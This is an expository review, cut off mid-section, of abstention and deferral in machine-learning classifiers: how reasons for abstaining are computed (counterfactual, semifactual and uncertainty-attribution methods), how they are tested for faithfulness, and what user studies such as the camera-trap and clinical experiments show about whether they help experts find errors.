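# Do explanations of AI abstention help domain experts find and fix errors, and how should user studies test it?

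## Abstention, its explanation, and what it means to find and fix an error

In machine learning, abstention is a system's decision to give no answer on a case because its answer is likely to be wrong. Most trained models cannot do this by default. A classifier trained to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" will return one of the two labels for any image, even a blurred or upside-down one. Adding an output that means "no answer" allows it to abstain. Researchers call this the reject option, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

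When an AI system in a hospital abstains, the case goes to a domain expert, meaning a person with professional training in the task, who must decide it with whatever the system still shows. The system could show a reason for abstaining. Whether that reason helps the expert find and fix errors depends on what counts as an error when the system gives no answer.

A language model abstains in words ("I am unable to answer"), which is usually called refusal. Deferral is abstention that hands the case to a human. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats learning to defer as a generalisation of the reject option. The system passes the case to an expert instead of incurring a fixed penalty for leaving it blank. Selective prediction means showing only the predictions that pass a reliability test.

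The term "refusal" causes confusion because it can also mean declining to answer for reasons other than likely error. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, lists three grounds for abstaining: the question may be ambiguous or unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may violate human values such as safety or privacy. Only the first two concern likely error. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a poison may be able to answer correctly, so an expert has no mistake to look for. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal representations that control abstention on these three grounds only partly overlap, though it tested just two small models.

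### A threshold on confidence

The simplest abstention mechanism is Chow's rule, which assigns a penalty of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and c to an abstention. If the system's best guess has probability p of being right, answering has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer only if p is greater than 1 − c. With c = 0.2, as in the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system answers only when p is above 0.8, and it makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96. With two possible answers, abstaining is worthwhile only if c is below 0.5, because guessing at random has an average penalty of 0.5.

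What does an abstention cost, though? Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, invite the reader to imagine putting a price on an autopilot that disengages itself. Their alternative uses two quantities that need no price. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f produces answers and g(x) is 1 if the system shows its answer on case x and 0 if it withholds it. Coverage is the average of g, the share of cases on which the system gives an answer. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers it does give:

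selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here E is the average over all cases, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Raising coverage tends to raise risk, which El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the risk–coverage trade-off. A designer can fix a tolerable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches give the same strategy as Chow's costs, which is to calculate the expected loss on each case and answer where it falls below a threshold.

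That result assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities, which nobody does. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a model estimates its confidence from data, as models normally do. A threshold can still work if the scores put the cases in roughly the right order. Geifman and El-Yaniv searched for a threshold that would keep the error rate under 1% for an image classifier with about 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. With that threshold, the classifier answered 78.6% of held-out pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong.

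To achieve that performance, the classifier withheld its answers for about 21% of the pictures. Without abstaining, it would have got only about 6.5% of all pictures wrong, so roughly three in four of the withheld answers were right.

A wrongful abstention withholds an answer that would have been correct. Some wrongful abstentions are unavoidable even under a perfect rule, and their explanations can be entirely true. For example, if c is 0.2 and the best guess has a true probability of 0.7, abstaining is the correct policy, even though the withheld answer would be right seven times in ten.

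### That, what and why

Take an invented patient with shortness of breath and a system that scores the possible causes. The screen could carry any of these messages:

- "No assessment for heart failure."
- "The score for heart failure would have been 58 out of 100."
- "The result for BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, is missing."

The top line tells the clinician that the system abstained, the middle one what it would have answered, and the last why it abstained. Designers combine these pieces of information in different ways. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) told clinicians only that the system had abstained, showing "the model defers to you" in place of the score. In *Second opinion needed*, a paper on uncertainty in medical machine learning, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) say the output "could still be displayed", with the abstention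 as a flag that a human should look again. Language models sometimes decline to answer and then offer a guess, which Wen and colleagues class as partial abstention.

Showing the score and the reason together makes it hard to measure the effect of the reason. If one group of clinicians sees only the blank and another also sees the score of 58 and that a blood test is missing, a difference between the groups could come from the score alone.

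Whether the system withholds its answer also determines the type of explanation. An abstention explanation gives the reason the system withheld its answer on a particular case. If the system shows its answer with a warning, the reason for its low confidence is an uncertainty explanation. Both differ from a prediction explanation, which gives the reason for the system's answer, whatever its confidence. For example, a heat map over the part of an X-ray that pushed a classifier towards "pneumonia" is a prediction explanation, and it may not show a radiologist why the classifier would be unsure.

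A confidence score cannot give the reason for abstaining either. *CHASE* (2026) points out that a single number does not show whether doubt comes from ordinary prediction error, data unlike the training data, or too little evidence to support any answer. Hendrickx and colleagues sort the causes into two groups. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right relationship between inputs and answer for cases like the one at hand, perhaps because two conditions look alike on the recorded measurements or because the model is too simple for the true pattern. More training data will not fix either problem. In novelty rejection, the case differs too much from anything in the training set, for example because a sensor is broken, the patient is unusual, or the population has changed over the years. These causes call for different responses from the expert, but any of them could produce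 a score of 0.58.

A system's design limits which reasons it can give for abstaining. A filter that inspects only the input, before the predictor runs, has an obvious reason for every rejection, which is that the case does not resemble the training data. Most ordinary classifiers have no information about how common or unusual an input is, so a threshold on their confidence will not reliably catch novel cases, let alone label them as novel. Computing a reason for an arbitrary system's abstention requires separate methods.

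### Which error, and what it means to fix it

With ordinary predictions an error is simple: the system gave an answer and the answer was wrong. Abstention splits this into four.

The answer the system withholds may be wrong. Abstention is meant to catch this error, and in one sense the system has already dealt with it, because nobody will act on an answer they don't see. The expert may also make the wrong decision on the withheld case, and this is the error that reaches the patient. The system may have been wrong to abstain. Finally, it may have shown a wrong answer on another case because its confidence cleared the threshold. A user who accepts that answer is over-relying on the system.

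The study by Jabbour and colleagues contained all of these kinds of error. Their model made 135 predictions about the causes of respiratory failure in 45 patients. The researchers chose 28 predictions for the mechanism to withhold. The model was right on only 10% of these, so about three of the abstentions were wrongful, which the researchers intended in order to imitate an imperfect mechanism. The model was right on 91% of the other 107, so nine or ten wrong predictions were still shown. Clinicians with no AI help were right 66% of the time on the conditions in the withheld group, so their own decisions were also a large source of error.

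"Finding and fixing" is also imprecise, because it covers three tasks. Error detection is judging correctly that an output is wrong. Error localisation is identifying which part of the output, input or reasoning is wrong. Error correction is replacing a wrong output with a right one. A pathologist might recognise that the system's tumour grade is wrong (detection), see that it counted an area of damaged tissue (localisation) and still assign the wrong grade (no correction). She might also reach the right grade by ignoring the system and grading the tumour herself, without detecting the error.

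These definitions fit awkwardly when the AI withholds its answer. If the answer stays hidden, the expert has no output to judge, so detection in the strict sense is impossible. The expert can still localise a problem in the input, such as a missing blood test or two contradictory records, and then give their own answer. That answer counts as a correction only if it replaces something, such as a first opinion the expert wrote down before reading the reason for abstention. Otherwise, the fair measure is whether the expert's decision was right.

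Model repair is a different activity, usually carried out by different people. Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, use the example of a mail filter that passes doubtful messages to a company's security department. A reason for each rejection would help the staff understand it and help developers improve the filter. But a reason could be very useful to the developers without helping the person who has to decide about the message. In medical imaging, for example, advice to retrain the model on scans from a new machine is useful to an engineer but doesn't help the current patient.

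### A thousand cases

A hypothetical example shows how much an explanation could help. A model receives 1,000 cases and would get 150 wrong if it answered them all. It abstains on 200, including 80 that it would have gotten wrong.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Withheld | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 80%. Selective risk is 70/800, or 8.75%, compared with an error rate of 15% at full coverage. The mechanism works, in that 40% of the answers it withholds are wrong, compared with 15% of the whole set. But 120 of its 200 abstentions are wrongful, and it misses 70 of the 150 errors.

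In Chow's terms, showing everything gives a loss of 150. Withholding gives a loss of 70 for the errors that remain plus 200c, where c is the loss from one abstention, measured in errors. Abstaining is therefore worthwhile if c is below 0.4, which may not be true when the withheld cases go to a busy specialist.

If the expert accepts all 800 shown answers and decides the 200 withheld cases herself with an error rate of e, the total number of errors is 70 + 200e. If she is wrong on 40% of the withheld cases, as the model is, the total is 150, the same as without abstention. At 20%, it is 110. If a good explanation then lowers her error rate from 20% to 15%, the total falls to 100. Her errors on the withheld cases fall by a quarter, and the overall error rate falls by one percentage point, from 11% to 10%.

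Cases that are too hard for a model may also be hard for experts. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians working without AI were wrong about a third of the time on the conditions where the model mostly failed. Applying a 34% error rate to the example, purely to illustrate scale, would give 138 errors, not much better than the 150 with no abstention. An error rate this high leaves more room for an explanation to help, but it may also mean that the information needed to decide is missing.

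However good the explanations are, they cannot directly bring the total below 70, because those errors are among the answers the system showed with confidence, where no abstention explanation appears. The explanations could still affect those errors indirectly. An expert who reads several times that the system withheld its answer because of a poor-quality scan might start to inspect scan quality on the shown cases too. Or she might conclude that the system abstains whenever it is likely to be wrong, and check the shown answers less. The arithmetic does not show which is more likely.

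The 120 wrongful abstentions are a separate problem because they withhold right answers. If the screen also showed what the system would have answered, the expert could use those 120 answers, but she would also risk adopting 80 wrong ones. A reason for each abstention might help her tell them apart.

### The case for giving reasons, and the case against

The argument that explanations of abstention help assumes that the system lacks something the expert has or can get. Kompa and colleagues suggest that when a model is highly uncertain about a patient, someone could request additional lab values. With an explanation such as "BNP is missing", the clinician knows which value to request, which a bare "I don't know" leaves unclear. Their other example is a model that locates organs in MRI scans and is given a scan of a patient with situs inversus, in which the organs are mirrored. A radiologist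 who reads that the layout is unlike anything in the training data can confirm it at a glance and set the system aside for a sound reason. Similarly, if a model abstains because the referral letter and the medication list disagree, an expert who is told this can telephone the patient.

An explanation of an abstention can improve a decision only if someone can act on the cause, the explanation names that cause correctly, and the expert hasn't already noticed it. The last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a competent clinician reading a chart may well notice a gap in the blood results unaided. Some causes also can't be acted on. When two diagnoses overlap on every available measurement, "this patient lies between the two" may be true but not help the clinician choose between them.

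The first reason to doubt that explanations of abstention help experts is that the explanations can be wrong. Artelt and colleagues altered a known set of input features, collected the cases that the system then rejected, and checked how many of the altered features the explanations identified. Depending on the dataset and classifier, explanations that ranked features by importance identified 18% to 58% of them, and explanations that described a change which would have avoided the rejection identified 4% to 50%. These figures measure how complete the explanations were. The study had no users, so it didn't test what experts would do with them. But a clinician who is given one of three true causes may stop looking for the other two.

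Reasons also take time to read. At thirty seconds each, the 200 messages in the worked example would take an hour and forty minutes, most of it spent on cases where the hidden answer was right.

Regular reminders of the system's weaknesses could also lead an expert to doubt the answers it does show. In the example, 730 of those 800 answers are right, and a good explanation prevented ten errors on the withheld cases. An expert who became suspicious enough to overturn ten of the 730 right answers, fewer than one in seventy, would cancel that gain.

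A notice that a model has abstained may change how people see a case, even when it gives no reason. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians rated the difficulty of cases on a four-point scale. Their ratings averaged 1.27 when the model deferred and 1.17 when there was no AI. The difference is small, but the researchers had expected it because they thought people would take a deferral as a sign of difficulty. They also suspect that some clinicians took it as a sign that the condition was absent. A stated reason such as "BNP is missing" might prevent that misreading, or it might convince the clinician that an ordinary case is a hard one. The experiment tested neither possibility, because no participant saw a reason.

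## How reasons for abstention are computed and tested without users

Some reasons for abstaining are easy to produce. For example, software can detect and report a missing blood test. But a model's confidence score can also be too low when no data is missing, and then software has to work out which inputs are responsible. Researchers have tried changing the inputs until the model answers, finding the inputs that force it to abstain, dividing its uncertainty among the inputs and, for written evidence, identifying the passages that conflict.

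### Changing the input until the model answers

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. The usual illustration is a refused loan, which the bank would have granted if the applicant had earned $500 more a month. For an abstention, the "different output" is any answer at all. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, look for the smallest change that lifts the model's certainty to the threshold:

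minimise ‖x − x′‖₁ subject to r(x′) ≥ θ

Here x is the case as recorded, x′ is the altered case, r is the certainty score, and θ is the threshold below which the system abstains. The expression ‖x − x′‖₁ sums the sizes of the changes to all features, which tends to favour changing a few features over many.

Their classifier, learning vector quantization, stores typical examples called prototypes and gives each new case the label of the nearest one. One of its certainty scores uses d₊, the squared distance from the case to the nearest prototype, and d₋, the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class.

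r = (d₋ − d₊) / (d₋ + d₊)

Suppose the model uses a single blood value, with a "healthy" prototype at 2, an "ill" prototype at 8 and a threshold of 0.6. A patient with a value of 4.5 has squared distances of 6.25 and 12.25, so r is 0.32 and the system abstains. At a value of 4, the squared distances are 4 and 16, and r is exactly 0.6. The explanation is therefore "the system would have answered if the value had been 4 instead of 4.5".

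The system also abstains on a value of 100, because both prototypes are so far away that r is only 0.06. The nearest value that would get an answer is 14. A clinician who saw only the two scores would know that both were low. The counterfactuals are more informative, since a change of 0.5 suggests a borderline patient and a change of 86 suggests a typing error.

A value of 5 is harder to explain because it lies midway between the prototypes. The system would answer if the value were 4 or 6, but it would give opposite diagnoses. The formula requires the model to become certain but doesn't specify which answer it should be certain of. Researchers call the existence of several valid counterfactuals the Rashomon effect. A clinician who sees only "4" might take it as a hint that the patient is healthy.

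Artelt and colleagues tested their method on four datasets with 12 to 30 features each, covering wine, breast cancer, liver fibrosis and chromosomal abnormalities in pregnancy. The number of features an explanation changed depended heavily on the certainty score. Explanations changed two to four features on average when the system abstained because a case was close to the boundary between classes, but 11 to 26 when it abstained because no class had a high enough probability. On three of the datasets, the higher figure was nearly every feature.

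The researchers also created abstentions with a known cause by adding noise to 30% of the features, then explained those abstentions. The explanations included 96% to 100% of the altered features with the score based on relative distance, but only 45% to 72% with the boundary score. However, a crude alternative that offered the most similar training case on which the system would have answered got 100% every time. On three of the four datasets, that case differed from the patient's in every feature. The test doesn't penalize explanations for including unaltered features, so one that lists all thirty measurements scores 100%.

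These calculations rely on the internal structure of one type of classifier. In *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, which reported the low recovery rates in the previous section, Artelt and colleagues treat the system as a black box. They generate many variations of the case, record which ones the system rejects, and fit a small decision tree to the pattern. The explanation is either the tree's most important features or a counterfactual calculated from the tree. This works with any abstaining system, but the tree may not reproduce the system's decisions. For one classifier on the fibrosis data, the trees rejected only 31% of the cases they were meant to explain, so the remaining explanations came from trees that would not have abstained.

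A semifactual explanation describes a change after which the system would still abstain. In the invented example, the system would have abstained on the patient with a value of 4.5 "even if the value had been 5.9". In *Even if*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) search for a change that is large, affects few features, leaves the system abstaining and does not lower its certainty. They then repeat the search, penalizing the reuse of features so that the next explanation uses different ones.

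Such an explanation might save a clinician from repeating a test when the system would still abstain after seeing the new result. But it covers only the altered value it gives. At a value of 6, the system would have answered. Artelt and Hammer also point out an "evil" use, persuading someone that nothing could have changed the outcome. In their experiments, the explanations usually changed about one feature, but the search did not always succeed. With one classifier on the fibrosis data, only 40% of the results met the definition of a semifactual.

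### Finding the values that guarantee an abstention

Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, compute the smallest set of feature values that guarantees a linear model will abstain, whatever values the other features take. A linear model computes a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results to a constant. Theirs answers "yes" if the score is above an upper threshold, "no" if it is below a lower one, and abstains in between.

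Take an invented model for heart failure with three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 6 × BNP + 2 × age − 1 × oxygen level − 3.5

A patient with 0.5 on every feature has a score of 3 + 1 − 0.5 − 3.5 = 0, which is between the thresholds of −1.2 and 1.2, so the model abstains. To test whether some of these values are enough to guarantee abstention, we can hold those values fixed and find the highest and lowest scores possible when the other features vary. The score is highest when every free feature with a positive weight is 1 and every free feature with a negative weight is 0, and lowest when these values are reversed.

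| Values held fixed | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Abstention guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.5 | 4.5 | No |
| BNP | −1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Age | −3.5 | 3.5 | No |
| Oxygen | −4 | 4 | No |
| BNP and age | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| BNP and oxygen | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| Age and oxygen | −3 | 3 | No |

No single value is enough to guarantee abstention, so the smallest explanations contain two. "BNP and age" means that the model would have abstained whatever the oxygen level, so measuring oxygen again will not produce an answer. "BNP and oxygen" is equally short and correct, but it means that the model would have abstained whatever the patient's age, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

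Unlike these two explanations, a counterfactual shows how to get an answer. With age and oxygen unchanged, the model would answer "yes" if BNP rose above 0.7 and "no" if it fell below 0.3. The same abstention has several correct explanations that would prompt different actions, so a user study has to state which type it gave people.

A person can check every combination of three features by hand, but thirty features have more than a billion combinations. Fernandes and Rocha therefore treat the search as an integer programming problem, in which a solver selects as few features as possible. The search took less than 6 milliseconds per abstention on average for nine of their ten datasets, and about 167 milliseconds for the tenth, which contains images of handwritten digits.

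The difficulty is therefore the length of the explanations, not the time needed to compute them. On a diabetes dataset, explanations for abstentions needed all eight features, compared with about four for the cases the model answered, though this is thin evidence because only three test cases led to an abstention. On the digits dataset, they needed about 533 of 784 pixels. Breast cancer was an exception, with two of 30 features. Explanations for abstentions were usually longer than those for answers because they must keep the score from crossing either of two thresholds, while explanations for answers involve only one.

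The explanations are also long partly because the guarantee is strict. It must hold for every combination of values within the free features' ranges, including combinations that no real patient has. Anchors, an older method that tests a sample of altered cases and accepts a rule that is right at least 95% of the time, gave much shorter explanations. On a spam dataset, its explanations included about two features per abstention, while the guarantee required 44 of 57. On the digits, they included none.

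### Dividing the uncertainty among the inputs

A clinician might prefer a ranking of the inputs by how much uncertainty each one causes, which uncertainty attribution methods produce. These methods explain a low confidence score, so they explain an abstention only if the system abstains because of that score.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called egRUE. It starts with a prediction model in which an encoder condenses the patient's data into a set of internal features and a predictor uses those features to make the diagnosis. The researchers add a decoder to rebuild the original data from the same features. They assume that the decoder will do this well for patients like those in the training data and badly for unusual ones, and that the predictor will make errors on the same unusual patients.

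If x_j is a feature's recorded value and x̂_j is the decoder's reconstruction, then

uncertainty = Σ_j |x_j − x̂_j| · ω_j, where ω_j = |φ_j| / Σ_k |φ_k|

φ_j is feature j's contribution to the prediction. To estimate it, egRUE takes the difference between the patient's value and a training case's value for that feature, multiplies it by how sensitive the prediction is to the feature, and averages the result over many training cases. It then divides each contribution by the total to get weights that add up to 1. Each feature's share of the uncertainty is its reconstruction error times its weight.

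For example, suppose the decoder is wrong by 0.8 on both smoking and diet. If smoking has a weight of 0.6 and diet a weight of 0.01, smoking contributes 0.48 to the uncertainty and diet only 0.008. An earlier version of the method had no weights, so the two would have counted equally.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, explain the connection between a feature's importance and uncertainty with the example of a model that predicts house prices mainly from size. For an exceptionally large house, size is both the main basis for the prediction and the main reason to doubt it.

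Wang and colleagues illustrate egRUE with a 71-year-old man whom a screening model wrongly classified as having lung cancer. The total uncertainty was 0.916, and "Smoker: yes" contributed just over half of it, 0.48. Sex contributed 0.24, alcohol 0.11 and age 0.07, and the remaining features together added about 0.016. An oncologist who saw this said that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was not enough and that one needed to know how much the man smoked.

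That response is sensible, but the oncologist supplied most of it. The figure of 0.48 means that smoking mattered to the prediction and that the decoder reconstructed it poorly. It does not show whether the entry was wrong, too coarse or just unusual given the man's other data. Knowing the number of cigarettes could improve the oncologist's own judgement, but it would not change the model's uncertainty, because the model's only input for smoking is yes or no.

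Other attribution methods use differences between the predictions of several versions of a model. In an approach by Bley and colleagues, which Schiller and colleagues used in their experiments, the model makes many predictions for the same case, each with random parts of its network switched off. An ordinary explanation method then calculates how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The approach attributes more of the uncertainty to features whose contributions vary more between predictions.

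CLUE, a method by Antorán and colleagues, is closer to a counterfactual. According to Schiller and colleagues, it alters an uncertain case using a generative model, which can produce realistic new inputs, and then maps the differences between the original and altered versions. Wang and colleagues object that this requires a second model and makes the explanation depend on synthetic data instead of the patient's own.

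### Naming the passages that conflict

A list of features is little help to a fact-checker with two articles that disagree. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, CLUE, in which a language model writes out which passages conflict and how the conflict affects its confidence. The method shares only its name and general aim with the CLUE of Antorán and colleagues, and it does not generate altered inputs.

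The language model receives a claim and two pieces of evidence and assigns a probability to each of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one verdict has all the probability and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.94, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39.

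A program next searches the model's attention weights, which control how much the processing of one word draws on another, for pairs of phrases from different texts that the model connects strongly. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three strongest pairs go into a prompt, and the original model gives its verdict and writes the explanation. An invented example is: "The first trial reports fewer infections among people who wore masks, but the second found no difference, which lowers confidence in the verdict." In a variant, the researchers also steer the model's attention towards the chosen phrases as it writes.

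With an explanation like this, an expert can check whether the two trials really disagree. But the program ranks the pairs by their importance to the verdict, and a phrase can matter to the verdict without causing any doubt. The model also doesn't reliably use the pairs it receives. Across three language models and two datasets, the explanations mentioned only 8% to 44% of the supplied pairs, and 20% to 83% of the pairs they mentioned came from elsewhere in the texts. When Sun and colleagues inspected the results by hand, they found fragments of phrases and some wrong labels.

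The method covers only conflicts in the evidence. If the model is unsure because there is too little evidence or because it lacks background knowledge, no pair of phrases will show that cause.

Sun and colleagues also used a separate language model to test whether each explanation logically implied the verdict. Explanations from their method passed 61% to 85% of the time, compared with 53% to 74% for a prompt that simply asked the model to explain its uncertainty. A high score may not be a good sign, because an accurate explanation of divided evidence should not imply any verdict very firmly.

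### Checking explanations against the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what affected the model's uncertainty. Most tests of faithfulness alter the input and check whether the uncertainty changes as the explanation implies.

For text, Sun and colleagues insert a random adjective or adverb, measure how much the entropy changes, and check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. A faithful explanation should mention the words that changed the entropy a lot and leave out the others. The score is a correlation, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. When the researchers just asked the models to explain their uncertainty, the score was slightly negative in all six combinations of model and dataset, from −0.03 to −0.13. With the researchers' method, it was between 0.005 and 0.10.

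The improvement is real, but a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The negative scores perhaps matter more for designing a user study, because a language model's fluent explanation of its uncertainty may have nothing to do with the cause of that uncertainty, and participants have no way to tell.

One common test for explanations based on features is remove-and-retrain, in which researchers delete the features ranked as most uncertain, retrain the model and measure its performance. Wang and colleagues report that performance on a colorectal cancer dataset stayed higher and steadier when they deleted the features chosen by egRUE than when they deleted those chosen by the unweighted version. They take this as evidence that egRUE identified the truly uncertain features. But deleting irrelevant features would also leave performance high, so the test does not clearly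 distinguish uncertain features from irrelevant ones. It also measures the effect on a whole dataset, while the expert needs a reason for one patient.

Schiller and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with eight metrics covering five properties:

- Faithfulness: replace the features with the highest attributions one at a time and see whether the uncertainty falls.
- Repeatability: run the method several times on the same case and compare the results.
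- Stability: change the case slightly, keeping the uncertainty about the same, and measure how much the explanation changes.
- Compactness: calculate whether the explanation concentrates on a few features or spreads the blame over many.
- Conveyance, a property they introduce: make one feature extreme, at four standard deviations above its average, and see whether it rises in the ranking. Moving from fifth place to first gives a score of (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8. Another conveyance metric compares the explanation with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty should spread through the model.

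They applied these to a wine-quality dataset with 11 features and to images of handwritten digits. On the wine data, they deliberately included SHAP and LIME, two popular explanation methods whose random sampling breaks the mathematical assumptions of the attribution approach, so both should score worse on a good metric.

When the calculation was repeated on the same wine, the feature rankings from the sound methods correlated at 0.96 or higher. For SHAP and LIME the correlation was between 0.005 and 0.13, so the order of the features was close to random. An expert using SHAP or LIME could see a different "main cause" each time they opened the same case.

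Other metrics did not reveal the problem. On cosine similarity, a second measure of repeatability, SHAP and LIME scored about 0.95 or more, nearly as high as the sound methods. The compactness scores suggest why, since SHAP scored 2.38 and equal blame for all 11 features would score 2.40. Lists of nearly equal numbers have high cosine similarity however much their order changes. SHAP also had the best stability score, probably because an explanation that spreads blame nearly equally has little room to change. On the faithfulness test, SHAP and LIME scored only slightly worse than the other methods.

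A known weakness of these faithfulness tests is that replacing a feature can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, which creates new uncertainty when the test is meant to measure a decrease. On the digits, the ranking-based conveyance test gave negative scores for every method, meaning that the parts of the image the researchers had altered tended to fall in the ranking. Schiller and colleagues could not tell whether the explanations or the test was at fault. The two conveyance metrics were also almost uncorrelated, which they interpret as a sign that the metrics measure different aspects of the same property.

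These experiments used two simple datasets and one approach to attribution, and the researchers describe them as illustrations. They still show that a single good score is weak grounds for choosing an explanation to show experts. A sensible minimum requirement is that the ranking be repeatable, since this is easy to check and a method that fails it will give participants in the same study different reasons for the same abstention.

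### Why a faithful reason may not help an expert

Suppose an explanation passes every test. It then describes the model correctly, but the expert has to decide about a patient.

In the lung-cancer example, the man's sex accounted for about a quarter of the uncertainty. Even if this is exactly right, it gives a doctor nothing to check or change. Counterfactuals have a similar problem. The formula that Artelt and colleagues use searches for a small change, whether or not that change is possible, so it could report that the system would have answered if the patient had been ten years younger. It could also change one blood value but not another that always changes with it. Researchers can add constraints to prevent this, but the resulting change is usually larger.

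Faithful explanations can also expose reasoning that makes no sense to a human. For one handwritten digit, the smallest set of pixel values that guaranteed an abstention contained 417. Fernandes and Rocha note that such pixels may lie outside the pen stroke, because the classifier may have learned to rely on the background. For someone who only has to decide whether the digit is a 3 or an 8, looking at the digit would be more useful than this explanation.

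However, a reason can be useful without being faithful. A note to ask how much a patient smokes could improve a doctor's decision even if smoking had no effect on the model's uncertainty and so did not explain the abstention. Better decisions in a user study would therefore not prove that the explanations were faithful, and a study might also find no improvement when they were.

Computer tests can't establish whether explanations help people. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that this is unclear for their own explanations and needs a proper user study, because "human usefulness" is hard to turn into a scoring function. Schiller and colleagues also leave user studies to future work. Wang and colleagues showed egRUE's explanations to a few medical experts, and Sun and colleagues asked people to rank theirs, but they did not test whether professional fact-checkers would catch more errors with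 the explanations.

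## Experiments in which the system says only that it abstains

The thousand-case example assumed that an expert decides the withheld cases with some fixed error rate, and most evaluations of selective prediction assume something similar. Researchers collect answers to the same cases from the model and from people working without AI, then calculate how well the two would have done together if the people had decided every case the model withheld. These people never learn that a system has abstained, so the result leaves out any effect that knowing this would have on their decisions.

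Four experiments told people that the system had abstained, but gave no reason for abstaining on the particular case. They therefore provide the baseline against which explanations should be compared. If the notice alone makes people look more carefully, researchers who compared explained abstentions with no AI at all would find an improvement and could easily misattribute it to the explanation.

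### A notice on camera-trap images

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people to decide whether photos from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. About seven in ten photos from these cameras show no animal, because wind or heat triggered the camera. The decision can be hard when the animal is a speck on the horizon. The AI model's predictions were 97.8% accurate on the images it kept and 57.7% accurate on the roughly 1% it deferred to people.

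The researchers picked 80 deferred images so that the model was right on half of them. Each of 198 online participants saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers assigned images to conditions at random, so differences in accuracy should come from the messages rather than the images.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
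|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues report the figures for hidden predictions directly, and the other two can be calculated from their averages. People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. The notice alone added 3.5 percentage points, a modest gain on a task where guessing would score 50%, but the notice contained no information about the picture.

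The researchers suspect that the notice helped because people took it as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder. They had no data on how long people spent on each image, so this is a guess. If it is right, a longer message that gives a reason might help in the same way, whether or not anyone uses the reason. The effect might also fade over a year of daily use, since each participant saw only 40 notices in a session of under half an hour.

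The "no message" condition also differs from working without AI, because participants had practised with the model's help and saw its messages on other images throughout the session. Some may have wondered why an image had no message.

The results for images the model misclassified are more relevant to finding errors. When people saw only the wrong prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In the other three conditions, they averaged 50.6%, about the same as guessing. Adding a notice of deferral therefore seems to have removed the harm done by a wrong prediction. People stopped following the prediction, but they still could not tell that it was wrong.

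This is the closest any of the four experiments comes to measuring error detection, because participants could see both an answer and a warning about it. The warning was the same for right and wrong predictions, so it could not help participants tell them apart. A reason that varied from image to image might help. For example, "the shape near the tree is partly hidden" would at least direct someone to the right part of the picture.

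The images may not contain much useful detail, however. People and the model tended to fail on the same images. Without seeing a prediction, people were right on about 66% of the images the model had gotten right and about 50% of those it had gotten wrong. If an image lacks the detail needed to answer the question, knowing why the model deferred won't add it.

Two domain experts who worked with the Serengeti images also took the survey. The notice improved accuracy for both, although the rest of the pattern differed slightly. Two people are too few to establish much, and Bondi and colleagues warn that the study's results are unlikely to hold for every dataset or level of expertise.

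### When hiding the answer is worth it

Withholding an answer removes a benefit as well as a risk. In the Serengeti experiment, showing the prediction without a notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had wrong. If q is the share of withheld predictions that are right, the average effect of showing them is

5.1q − 8.7(1 − q)

This is positive only if q is above about 63%. The experiment fixed q at 50%, so hiding the predictions was the better policy. On the full set of deferred images, where the model was right 57.7% of the time, the loss from showing the predictions would have been less than one point.

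Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, found a much larger loss from wrong suggestions. They asked 108 lay participants whether phrases that shoppers had written were about a laptop or a jacket. Twenty of the phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", which 63% of a separate group of annotators had marked "don't know / unsure".

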